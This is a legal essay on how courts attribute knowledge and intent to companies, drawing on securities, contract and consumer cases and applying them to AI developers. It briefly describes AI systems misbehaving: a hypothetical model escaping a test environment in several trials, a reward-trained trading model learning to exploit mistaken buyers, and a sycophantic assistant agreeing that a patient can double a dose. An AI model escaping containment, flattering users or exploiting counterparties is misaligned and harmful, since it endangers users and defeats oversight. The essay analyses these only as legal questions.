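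Posner found it "exceedingly unlikely" that the defendants had made innocent mistakes based on bad information from below, since the statements concerned the company's most important products and the chief executive had made most of them himself. He added that investors can sometimes show a company's scienter without naming the people responsible. If General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, anyone senior enough to approve the announcement would have known it was false.

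The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, quoted this example a few months later in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008). Dynex and a subsidiary had sold bonds backed by loans to buyers of manufactured homes. Between August 1999 and November 2001, the share of borrowers behind on their payments rose from 1.35% to 5.01%. In 2003 Dynex disclosed that it had understated repossession rates on one set of loans by about 34%, and some bonds eventually lost up to 85% of their price. A pension fund that had bought about $450,000 of the bonds alleged that the companies had deliberately bought bad loans and then misled investors about why the bonds were failing.

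The trial judge found the allegations against the two executives the fund had named insufficient, but let the case against the companies continue. The Second Circuit agreed that this was possible in principle, because the rules for a complaint differ from the rules for proof. Investors must prove at trial that some agent of the company acted with scienter, but their complaint need only raise a strong inference that "someone whose intent could be imputed to the corporation" did so.

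The pension fund failed even that test, though the judges let it try again. It had pointed to raw data on loan collections, but not to any report that contradicted the public statements. The only motive it alleged was a wish to look profitable, which nearly every company has. The people who wrote the statements might not have known that staff were ignoring the lending guidelines.

Lawyers often call this approach "collective scienter", a misleading name because it suggests adding together what different employees knew, as the First Circuit allowed in the bank prosecution. Erickson's term, the "anonymous fraudster", is better, because the General Motors example assumes that at least one executive knew everything needed for the fraud and only the name is missing. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has also said that some form of collective scienter might be appropriate in some cases.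 But Erickson finds that neither it nor the Second Circuit has relied on the theory to let a case go ahead, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit questioned whether the theory was viable at all.

The distinction may matter less in settlement talks. If investors survive the motion to dismiss by alleging that some unnamed person had the intent, the company will probably settle before the investors have to identify anyone.

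### The middle list

Omnicare supplied medicines to elderly patients across most of the United States. In its annual filings, the company said it believed its billing practices "materially comply" with government requirements. John Stone, the vice president for internal audit, had checked samples of its claims to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. According to the complaint, his audits found widespread false claims and missing paperwork.

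Judge Moore (2014), in *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation*, settled on a rule for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states. The court had taken a broad view in a 2005 case against the tyre maker Bridgestone, where it attributed a chief executive's knowledge to the company although the complaint did not connect him to the false statement. It dismissed the claim against him personally but kept the one against the company.

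The new rule, which Moore took from an article by Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal, lists the people whose states of mind may count. It includes anyone who made, authorised, prepared or reviewed the statement, or supplied information for it. It also includes senior managers and directors who ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded the false statement after it came out. This last group goes beyond the Fifth Circuit's rule because it can include a director who played no part in a filing but later learned that it was false and left it uncorrected.

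Stone was on the list, having supplied information for the filings and reviewed them. The list excluded the chief compliance officer because he might have left before the most relevant audits. It also excluded the chief operating officer, who had ordered one of the audits but, as far as the complaint showed, had not seen its results or worked on the filings.

The investors still lost, even though Stone's knowledge was attributed to the company. The judges saw too little indication that anyone had meant to defraud the public. The investors alleged no specific motive, and a long time had passed between the filings and the disclosure of the audits. Their most suggestive allegation was that Stone had shared the results of one audit with the chief executive, who then told him to look for another job. Moore called the inference from this speculative, "however persuasive its logic", because the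 investors did not specify in the complaint what results Stone had shared.

The court thus treated knowledge and intent separately even after it had chosen whose mind to examine. The Sixth Circuit separated them further in a later case against General Cable. An executive had known for months about theft and accounting errors in Brazil, and investors argued that he had been reckless in passing on his division's figures. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016), a law firm's summary, reports that the judges attributed his knowledge to the company but not his state of mind, because he had made no public misstatement himself. That is hard to reconcile with the Omnicare list, which expressly includes people who only supply information.

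### Employees who knew but did not speak

Kimberly-Clark and Avanos Medical made a surgical gown for staff treating patients with diseases such as Ebola, and said it met the highest level of an industry standard for protection. In a separate consumer case in California, three employees testified about its failed tests. The president of the healthcare division had held a meeting about the failures, and a marketing director had prepared documents about them for senior executives. A third employee testified that the chief executive had heard about the problem. The jury found that the companies had intentionally misled consumers.

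An investor, Ronald Jackson, used this testimony to argue that the companies had also defrauded shareholders. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit accepted that the three employees knew about the failures. But it found "no connective tissue" between those employees and the statements to investors, because nothing in the complaint showed that any of the three had written or reviewed the statements. The employees also lacked scienter themselves, since they had tried to raise the alarm.

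If a senior officer had ignored their warnings, that officer might have acted fraudulently. But the marketing director had only assumed that the chief executive saw the presentations, and Jackson had not appealed the trial judge's ruling that the case against the chief executive was too weak. Jackson also argued that senior managers must have known because the gown was a "key product", but offered little support beyond that label. A similar argument had worked against Tellabs, where the investors had given sales figures, quotations from the chief executive and detailed accounts from 26 confidential sources.

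The law firm Proskauer welcomed the decision because it kept attention on the statements, which are the violation in a securities case. A company can hide a defect from surgeons without lying to shareholders, and different people may be responsible for each. The Second Circuit doubted that the same employees' states of mind would matter in both lawsuits.

The employees who document a problem most carefully are often the least likely to have fraudulent intent, so their knowledge helps investors only if it reached someone connected with the statement. Investors must trace how it got there before they can see the company's internal documents.

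### Arguments for a narrower or wider rule

Supporters of the narrower rules worry that, in hindsight, investors can usually find someone in a large company who knew something inconsistent with a public statement. Moore considers a low-level employee, perhaps in another country, who knows of a fault in a product while executives at headquarters praise it in good faith. If that employee's knowledge were enough for fraud, investors could sue after almost any fall in the share price and press for a settlement, and companies might respond by saying less.

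It is also unclear who benefits when a company pays, because the money ultimately comes from its current shareholders, many of whom may have been misled too. According to Erickson, the median settlement is consistently less than 3% of investors' losses, and typical investors, who spread their money across many companies, are in effect paying themselves. Erickson therefore defends these lawsuits mainly as a deterrent.

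Deterrence is another argument for a wider rule. A common worry is that a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its departments apart. Executives usually have insurance or a promise that the company will cover their costs, so the threat of personal liability may not deter them much. The company can also often prevent fraud more easily than a court can identify the culprit afterwards.

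Moore thought the Omnicare list dealt with most of this problem, because it covers employees who knowingly give their superiors false information. But it works less well when employees say nothing. If nobody asks the auditors or evaluators for their results, they have supplied no information for the statement and may not be on the list.

Erickson proposes that courts keep the existing ways of attributing an individual's scienter to the company and add another, based on how the company designed its reporting lines and compliance work. A structure that stops information from reaching the people who speak to investors makes fraud more likely while keeping those people innocent. Erickson would let a court treat such a design as a sign of the organisation's "intent". The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines already consider a company's compliance programme when measuring its culpability. Erickson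 aims to hold companies responsible for frauds they could have prevented, especially where prevention would have cost little.

Like Diamantis's sliding test, the proposal comes close to punishing negligence. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress had aimed this statute at conduct "quite different from negligence", and it has since warned against expanding private lawsuits under it. A company may have bad reporting lines because it grew quickly or reorganised badly, without anyone hoping to deceive investors. Erickson defends the scienter requirement because it protects companies that negligently fail to discover information, so the new category would need to clearly exclude them. The Sixth Circuit was already wary of such a step, and dropped the corporation itself from Abril and Olazábal's original list as "highly theoretical".

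A narrower version of Erickson's proposal would have a better chance. A footnote in *Southland* quotes a 1985 decision suggesting that investors could arguably succeed if management "had recklessly failed to set up a procedure" for getting correct information to the market. Under that approach, a court would still need evidence that managers saw, or must have seen, an obvious danger in how information moved. This would reach fewer companies than Erickson wants, but it would preserve the distinction between reckless and merely poor design.

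### A hypothetical false safety statement

When an AI developer tells investors that its models are safe, the people who drafted the statement may not have done or fully understood the technical work it depends on.

Suppose the evaluators at a hypothetical publicly traded AI company record that a new model escaped from a test environment in 6 of 40 trials, which counts as a failure under the company's own rules. The disclosure team, which is finishing the annual report, writes that the model "passed all pre-release safety tests", relying on an internal status page that nobody has updated since before the escape test. The chief executive signs the report. The evaluators never see the draft, and nobody involved in the report has read their findings. When the failure becomes public, the share price falls sharply.

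If a court added up what the employees knew, it would find that the company knew its statement was false. Under *Southland*, investors would have to look at the people who wrote, approved or supplied information for the statement, and none of them knew about the failure. Whoever maintained the status page resembles Posner's clerk. The outcome would change if that person had deliberately left the page out of date to help the launch, because someone who supplied information would then have meant to mislead.

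The investors' best argument would be recklessness. A drafter who writes "all" without asking the evaluators takes a risk, and the Second Circuit said in *Dynex* that failing to check information one had a duty to monitor can support an inference of scienter. Relying on the status page might well be reckless if it warned that results were still missing, but the mistake looks careless at most if the page had always been accurate before. An unopened email with the test report attached would fall somewhere in between. Under an actual-knowledge standard, it would raise the same problem as Sulyma's retirement notices, but ignoring an email headed "failed safety test" could still be reckless.

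The General Motors example would help the investors only if the falsehood were much bigger. If the model had failed every test, or if the company had shelved it internally as unsafe, a judge could infer that somebody senior must have known. That inference is harder to draw from one failure among many tests, even for the company's flagship model. If the case did reach trial, the investors would lose under *Dynex* unless they proved that a particular person was at least reckless.

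Under the *Omnicare* list, the evaluators' state of mind would count only if they had supplied information for the annual report or reviewed it. The list would also include a senior safety manager who read the finished report a week later, recognised the error and said nothing, but the example has no such person. Under *Jackson*, the lack of any connection between the evaluators and the annual report would probably be enough to defeat the claim, and any attempts they made to warn colleagues would be evidence against an intent to deceive.

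Erickson's approach would require a court to ask why no one compared the two documents. Adding the head of evaluations to the annual report's approval list would have taken almost no effort. If the company simply overlooked this, its failure still looks like negligence. It would look quite different if a manager had removed the evaluators from the list after they objected to an earlier draft. But that manager might also have been reckless under the existing rules, so investors might not need a new category of scienter to hold the company liable.

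The required state of mind also depends on the wording of the statement. "Passed all pre-release safety tests" is a claim about past events, so recklessness is enough. Investors would have a harder case if the company had written only that it believed its safeguards were adequate. The Sixth Circuit treated Omnicare's stated belief about its own compliance as "soft information", for which investors must show actual knowledge that the statement was false. A vague reassurance therefore carries less legal risk than a precise claim about test results, although the precise claim is more useful to investors.

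Suppose the disclosure team had used an AI system to draft the report, and the system had processed both the evaluators' findings and the outdated status page. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a short post on a corporate law blog, suggests that the question may be whether it is reckless to use AI to draft such documents at all. A court taking that approach would judge whether the people who chose the tool and checked its work were reckless. Using it with careful human review would hardly be an extreme departure from ordinary care, but publishing its draft unchecked might be, if the system had invented test results before. The court would still have to decide whether the company knew a fact that only the software had processed.

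## Software that acts for a company: cases from Singapore and Australia

In 2017, trading programs on a Singapore exchange made contracts at absurd prices before any human had seen them. One side then argued that the contracts were a mistake, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what the other side had known in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

### The fallback price

Quoine ran an exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. So that there was always something to buy, Quoine also placed offers itself, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. This program accounted for about 98% of such trades. B2C2, an English trading firm, made offers there with its own program. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had written nearly all of it.

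Boonen's program calculated its prices from the twenty best offers already on the exchange. Without enough offers, it would have stopped working, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. For sales of ether, he first set the fallback very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market rate at the time of the disputed trades was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing offers. Over the next six days, the existing offers dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated from the few remaining prices that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, by then B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309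 ether for more than 3,090 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if that side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake, although nobody at B2C2 had heard about the trades until they were over.

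### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was Boonen's. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what its programmer had set it to do. A judge can therefore trace a strange price back to the person who chose it and ask why he did.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face and to ask what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not arranged to review the terms first.

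The trial judge had also looked to the programmer's knowledge, and critics objected that nobody can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that a programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also extended the inquiry to anyone running the program, and to the whole period up to the moment of the contract. If someone learns that a program is about to profit from another trader's error and leaves it running for that reason, the programmer's original innocence is no defence.

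The majority found that Boonen had no such knowledge. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought sales at that price were unlikely and had never considered borrowers whose positions the exchange might close automatically. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades.

The Singapore Court of Appeal set out the programmer rule at length, but it had another reason for holding that the contracts were not void. The customers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

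### Lord Mance's dissent

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he had known at the time and read like the reaction of someone who had not planned for such an event. Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, thought it showed that any trader would have spotted the error at once.

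Lord Mance argued that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Nobody could have foreseen these particular trades, so under that test Quoine had to show that every conceivable sale at the fallback price would be a mistake. He would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances of the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and using them should not bind people to a contract that anyone could see resulted from a breakdown. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any third party.

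This seems the fairer result for a windfall, but it doesn't show that B2C2 knew anything when the contracts were made. The test is what somebody would have known if they had been watching. That may be enough to undo a bargain, where the loser gives back money it never expected to have. In a fraud case, the same test would punish a company for knowledge that nobody had. Lord Mance compared his test to the civil rule on dishonestly helping someone breach a duty, but under that rule a court first establishes what the helper actually knew, then applies an objective standard of honesty.

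### A model that nobody programmed

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on years of trading data and rewarded it for profit. The model learns to quote enormous prices whenever offers are scarce, because buyers in the data occasionally accepted them. No engineer chose the figure of 10 bitcoin, and none can explain why the model produced it.

Such a model can still be deterministic in the sense that the same input should produce the same output if the company fixes the weights and turns off random sampling. But by "deterministic" the Singapore judges also meant that a program does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop responses of its own. The engineers in this example wrote the training procedure, and the model's response to a thin market came out of the training. The programmer rule works only if the output can be traced to somebody's decision about that output, and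 here it can be traced only to a reward and a large amount of data.

If courts applied the rule literally, it would protect B2C2 even more than it did in the real case. Engineers who never thought about such prices could hardly have known that only mistaken buyers would accept them. A company might then benefit from knowing as little as possible about its own model.

Two parts of the majority's reasoning reduce this problem. Where constructive knowledge is enough, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested a profit-seeking model in a thin market. The court also considers knowledge gained up to the time the contract is made, so an operator who sees bizarre sales in Monday's log can't claim ignorance if the model makes more of them on Tuesday.

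However, the operator may not understand what the log means. If a tester had seen the model quote such prices and a trader on duty had known that the exchange was failing, but the two had never spoken, the court would again have had to decide whether to combine their knowledge. This difficulty did not arise in the real case because Boonen was B2C2's director, programmer and main witness. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Some scholars now propose counting software as part of the company's mind.

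### Captain Cook College

The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a college that changed how it enrolled students. Some of the judges inferred what the college intended from the change itself. The case had little to do with software, but that reasoning may suit a trained model better than searching for its programmer.

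Captain Cook College sold online diplomas for up to A$20,000. The government lent students the money and paid it straight to the college. Students could withdraw for free until the first "census date", about two weeks into the course, when they became liable for the first part of the loan plus a 20% fee. Recruitment agents brought in more than 90% of the students and earned commission when those students passed a census date. The college and its agents could therefore make money from people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course, as long as those people stayed enrolled past the first census date.

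The college had two safeguards against this. Its staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent would not be with them, to check that they understood the commitment and were able to study. Staff also withdrew students who had not engaged with the course online and whom they could not contact before the first census date.

Agents complained that enrolment was "convoluted and difficult" and took students elsewhere. Enrolments had been falling since April 2015. On 7 September the college began letting agents start the phone call themselves while sitting with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing absent students.

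| | Ten months before the change | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login to the learning system | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those that did not lead to a completed course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees the college claimed and did not refund | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

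About A$46 million of the later fees came from students who had never logged in. A new government cap on loans stopped enrolments in December 2015, but the college kept claiming fees until September 2016 for students already enrolled.

The consumer regulator sued under a statute that bans "unconscionable" business conduct. The ban can apply to a system of conduct, even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to mislead anyone and had only increased the risk that they would.

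Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that the regulator did not have to prove such an intention. The statute allowed them to consider what was reasonably foreseeable, and the college already knew that its agents' misconduct was common. They accepted a real difference between wanting agents to cheat and wanting more enrolments while knowing that agents cheated, but held that the college had still taken advantage of the students who were cheated.

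### What Blake Wills knew

The regulator also sued Blake Wills, who was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, when the safeguards were removed. He became the college's acting chief executive only on 20 November 2015. To make him personally liable, the regulator had to prove that he was "knowingly concerned" in the college's conduct.

Wills argued that he could be liable only if he knew the conduct was against conscience. The High Court of Australia held that he needed to know the facts that made it unconscionable, but not that the law would call it unconscionable. This standard is still demanding because, under an earlier criminal case that the judges followed, wilful blindness can count as knowledge of the facts, but negligence and recklessness cannot.

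A lower court had found that Wills knew enough only from the day he became acting chief executive, because he had not fully appreciated how much the safeguards mattered. The High Court set an earlier date, 7 September. In late 2014 the college had investigated an online campus that another firm, Sero, ran on its behalf without withdrawing absent students. About 85% of the Sero students who passed a census date had never logged in. Wills was told about these findings at least three times by February 2015, so he knew what tended to happen without the safeguard. He had also overseen the changes, and he chose not to give evidence. Site was liable through him, which made this a fairly ordinary case of attribution.

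### Reading intention from a system

Elise Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets out a different way of finding a company's state of mind, called *systems intentionality*. On this view, a company's knowledge and intentions consist in its systems, policies and practices, which also reveal them. A judge interprets the system the company runs from day to day objectively, much as judges interpret a contract, and does not first have to find a guilty employee. In the Bank of New England case, the tellers' actual practice would matter at least as much as the memo they ignored.

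Under this approach, the way a company has arranged its employees' work may be directed at deceiving a customer even if none of the employees means to. The approach does not add up their individual aims.

Justice Gordon adopted much of this reasoning, writing that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". She observed that knowledge can also be inferred from a system, since a predatory business model, for example, makes money only if there are vulnerable customers to exploit. Her list of useful evidence includes staff scripts, bonus criteria, complaint processes, audit results and "default settings on automated programs". She inferred from the way the college had dismantled its safeguards that it meant to keep unwitting or unsuitable students enrolled past the census date to raise revenue.

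It is less clear how many of the other six judges agreed. According to Bant, Justice Edelman separately reached a similar position, which he preferred to call "systems liability", and treated it as a general principle that the statute reflects. Bant finds it "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's analysis, while Cheong, who writes about English company law, says more firmly that they supported it. That would make four judges out of seven. But Gageler and Jagot reached the same result without the theory, and if they were right that the statute required no intention, the college would have lost anyway. Bant accepts that the endorsement was partial, and a later court could confine the theory to consumer law.

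Cheong argues that English law lacks a stable way to deal with fault spread across an organisation. Parliament has instead widened the group of managers whose offences count as the company's.

### Carelessness or purpose

The college called its enrolment processes "imperfect", as Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* reports, and told the court that unconscionability was "not a standard attracted by imperfect systems or carelessness". If judges infer purpose from a bad outcome, any failed safeguard could look deliberate. Gordon's remark that systems are "inherently purposive" doesn't fully answer this concern, because systems built for a purpose often have effects that nobody wanted.

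Her stronger reply relies on what the college knew and how it expected to make money. About half of its enrolled students were leaving before the first census date, largely because staff withdrew them. Three weeks before the change, a manager wrote to the chief executive urging him to keep both the rigorous checks and the withdrawals. The college removed the safeguards because they stopped students from reaching the date on which it got paid. The plan would raise revenue by keeping more of those students enrolled, so their continued enrolment is hard to describe as an accidental side effect. The trial judge noted that if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it, "the situation would have been quite different".

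This is convincing on these facts, but it depends heavily on what specific people knew and wrote. The manager's warning and the Sero findings show that the college understood what the safeguards did. Without such evidence, a system's design will often be consistent with either carelessness or purpose. The company's response to the results may then be more revealing. The college saw its loan revenue rise by 255% in the first month and kept claiming fees for another year.

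### Applying the approach to AI

For a trained model, systems intentionality has an advantage over the programmer rule because a court would not need to find the author of a particular answer. It could ask why the company trained the model as it did, which safeguards it added or removed, and why it kept the model in service.

Suppose an AI company's tests show that a filter blocks many dangerous medical answers, but the company removes it to win back users who find it annoying. That is close to what the college did. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o looks more like a mistake, because the company had no test for sycophancy and soon withdrew the update. A court might see the update differently if the company had known about the flattery and kept it because it increased use of the product.

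The company that sold its chat assistant to clinics falls somewhere in between. Neither rewarding the model for good user ratings nor failing to ask the evaluators about medicines shows that the company aimed to endanger patients. Continuing to sell the same model to clinics after several patients had been harmed would be much stronger evidence of that aim.

Judges in both cases left room for such arguments. Lord Mance wrote that the law has to adapt to algorithms and artificial intelligence so that it produces the results people would expect from "reason and justice". In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant considers applying systems intentionality to governments, partly because they are automating core public functions.

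Gordon's reference to default settings gives Australian courts a starting point, but a person normally chooses a default, as Boonen chose the fallback price. A behaviour that a model learned in training is different because the company may not know it exists. The argument that the company adopted the behaviour becomes much stronger once someone there has noticed it and the company keeps using the model anyway.

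## Proposals to count software as part of a company's mind

The Singapore judges could consider what the man who wrote B2C2's program knew. When software has learned how to do a job from data, there may be no such person. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, argues that the law should sometimes treat such software as part of the company's mind.

### Software in an employee's job

Suppose a bank's trading program can read the bank's files. It detects that certain phrases tend to appear in the merger department's documents shortly before a company's share price jumps, and it starts buying the shares early. A human trader who did this would know the information was confidential, and the bank would be responsible for what the trader knew. But nobody at the bank told the program to use those documents or noticed that it did.

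Respondeat superior doesn't help a prosecutor when software causes the harm, because software isn't an employee and has no state of mind to attribute. Writing for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis accepts that the rule still works when an employee deliberately designs software to break the law. Careless design may be enough for some claims, but many serious offences require purpose or knowledge. Software that teaches itself can also do harm "even if all the humans involved are entirely innocent". Diamantis thinks this encourages companies to replace employees with software before testing it properly, since the same misconduct is legally safer when software commits it.

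To fill the gap, he borrows the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and carries it everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

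Diamantis would let courts treat a company as if it knew some of the information on its servers and intended some of the decisions its software makes. He offers this as a legal fiction and does not claim that software has a mind of its own.

The main condition is that the software must be doing an employee's job. A court would then treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) reaches a similar result by comparing software to staff, and requires that the company both substantially control and substantially benefit from the algorithm. The bank's trading program would meet both conditions. They are harder to apply when a clinic rents a chat assistant, because the clinic benefits from it every day but only the developer can retrain it.

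The court still has to decide which state of mind goes with the behaviour, and *Corporate Criminal Minds* had already proposed a way to do it. Jurors can't look inside a defendant's head, so they choose the state of mind that best explains what the defendant did in the circumstances. The article proposes that they judge a company as a whole in the same way, much as Justice Gordon inferred the Australian college's purpose from its enrolment system. If the bank's program bought shares before forty mergers on which the bank was advising, and before no others, the best explanation is that it was using the merger files.

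Bradley (2016), in *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime*, finds the argument elegant because people already blame companies in much the way they blame individuals. Accepting it would also clear some companies that are liable under respondeat superior. In one case, an in-house lobbyist defrauded his company to make illegal payments to politician friends. The court thought the company seemed more like a victim, but upheld the charges against it because the lobbyist might also have meant to help it. A jury that considered the company as a whole might well have acquitted it.

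The same behaviour can have different causes in software and in employees. If a loan officer rejected applicants of one race far more often than others with similar finances, a jury might infer prejudice. A lending model could produce the same pattern because it had learned to rely on postcodes. Even if the law treated software and employees alike, the jury would still have to work out which explanation was right.

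Equal treatment of software and people can also favour a company. US law doesn't usually treat it as an illegal agreement when managers at two retailers match each other's high prices without communicating. Under equal treatment, the same rule would apply if the retailers' pricing programs learned to do this.

### Perrier's knowledge score

Perrier starts from the same philosophical thesis and tries to quantify what a company knows. The number depends on how easily and reliably the company could establish a given fact, written φ (phi). In the clinic example, φ could be the evaluators' finding that the chat assistant sometimes goes along with false beliefs about medicines.

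Suppose the release team could have looked for this finding with an AI search tool. The tool works in three steps. It retrieves documents, a language model writes an answer from them, and a checking program compares the answer with the sources. Perrier gives each step an error rate. Call them *r* for retrieval, *g* for generating the answer and *v* for verifying it. *T* is the expected time or other cost of the whole procedure, and τ (tau) is a reference time that sets how much delay is acceptable. The procedure's score is:

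score = (1 − r) × (1 − g) × (1 − v) ÷ (1 + T/τ)

The product of the three brackets is the chance that every step works, assuming that an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more likely. The last term reduces the score for delay, from no reduction for an instant search to a half for one that takes the whole reference time.

A company usually has several ways to find something out. The organisational knowledge score, S_S(φ), is the highest score any of them gets. If it reaches a threshold, θ, Perrier treats the company as knowing φ. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the legal standard. Perrier proposes no value for it in law, but uses 0.7 in a simulation.

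The numbers below are invented. The reference time is ten minutes, and the threshold is 0.7.

| | AI search that covers the evaluators' folder | AI search that leaves the folder out | Asking colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 1 minute | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Retrieval error | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| Generation error | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Verification error | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance that every step works | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
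| Divided by (1 + T/τ) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If the search tool covers the evaluators' folder, the company's best score is 0.81, so it counts as knowing about the failures. If the tool leaves the folder out, all it can find is a stray copy of the results, which it finds one time in five. Asking colleagues then gives the best score, 0.20, so the company doesn't count as knowing.

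Perrier then separates the legal states of mind by what the company did with the procedures it had:

- It has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable procedure and got the result.
- It has constructive knowledge if such a procedure was available and nobody ran it.
- It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a cheap and nearly certain check, for example by keeping a folder out of the search because of what the folder might contain.
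- It is reckless if it relied on a procedure that it had clear evidence was unreliable.
- It is negligent if it never built reasonable systems for finding out about important risks.

The release team never searched, so the company has constructive knowledge at most. That would not be enough for the clinics' fraud claim, which requires actual knowledge or recklessness. The model makes more difference when software has already produced the answer. An automatic report could give the company actual knowledge even if no employee had opened it, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling on Sulyma's unread notices.

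The choice of reference time can affect the score more than anything the company does. If a judge allowed an eight-hour working day instead of ten minutes, asking colleagues would score 0.90, and the company would count as knowing about the failures without any search tool. Perrier's simulation has the same problem. In it, two imaginary firms searched 62 invented documents, one firm using keywords and the other using AI. In the test of actual knowledge, the keyword search found everything it needed in 5.9 seconds but scored only 0.63, because the reference time was evidently about ten seconds. Few judges would conclude from a six-second search that the company lacked the knowledge.

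Some of the incriminating documents in the simulation used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. The keyword search missed the evidence of biased hiring because the documents didn't use the expected words, but the AI search found it. A company with AI search has less excuse for missing such a document.

For actual knowledge, Perrier proposes adding a margin to each measured error rate, which is larger when the company has done less testing. Suppose the company measured each error rate in the first column on 200 trials. At 95% confidence, Perrier's suggested margin adds almost nine percentage points to each rate, and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.61. With 2,000 trials, the margin is under three points and the score is 0.75. The same search with the same result would therefore give the company actual knowledge only if it had tested the tool more thoroughly, so a company could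 avoid actual knowledge by testing less. Perrier responds that relying on an untested system for important decisions may be reckless. That closes the loophole where recklessness is enough for liability, but not where a statute requires knowledge.

Perrier also misreads the score in one example. A manufacturer's monitoring system finds that a medical device fails 0.1% of the time, twice the permitted rate. Perrier says a low score shows that the claim "the device is safe" is false. But a low score means only that the company lacks a quick and reliable way to establish the claim. The monitoring is reliable, so the company should get a high score for the opposite claim, that the device exceeds the limit.

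### Software as evidence about its developers

In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang treat software as evidence about the people who built and deployed it, not as part of the company's mind. They reject legal personhood for AI because such a "person" could take the blame but would have no money and could not go to prison.

The framework examines a system's goals, predictions and safeguards. The goals are evidence of intent. A reward for getting round copyright protection would suggest that the engineers who wrote it intended infringement, while a reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. The predictions are evidence of what the developer could foresee, especially if the system logged a warning about the harm that later happened. The safeguards are evidence of how much care the developer took.

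For safeguards, they use a formula from negligence law, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a medical filter costs $50,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so leaving out the filter would be negligent. The 1% might come from the system's own risk estimates.

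The article bases its treatment of intent partly on *Bank of New England*, which it cites for the idea that courts can combine employees' "knowledge and purpose" into a single corporate mind. The decision supports combining only their knowledge, and even the passage quoted in the article is only about knowledge. The jury had to find separately that the bank had acted wilfully.

This weakens the argument less than it otherwise would, because the article has a better precedent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed liability for a company that distributed software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. A reward designed for infringement would be similar evidence of purpose, and a court could ask the engineers who wrote it what they meant it to do, without having to combine different people's aims.

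The method is less convincing for goals that a model developed in training. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings is evidence that the company wanted users to like GPT-4o's answers, but not that anyone wanted the model to flatter them.

### Does a company know every fact its model could state?

Suppose the company's chat assistant would have correctly said that doubling a patient's dose was dangerous if the company had asked it directly, but nobody did. When the patient suggested that doubling the dose was fine, the assistant agreed.

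Under Diamantis's approach, much depends on how the company used the model. Otto relies on his notebook to remember addresses, but this company sold its assistant to clinics and didn't itself rely on it for medical facts, so the warning is more like a page in a library book that Otto has never opened. If the company had assigned the model to review safety claims and it had reported the danger, the report should count as a human reviewer's would.

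Diamantis's two-factor test for scattered knowledge, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, could also limit how much of a model's knowledge is attributed to a company. The test would protect a company that failed to ask the model an obscure question if no competitor would have asked it either.

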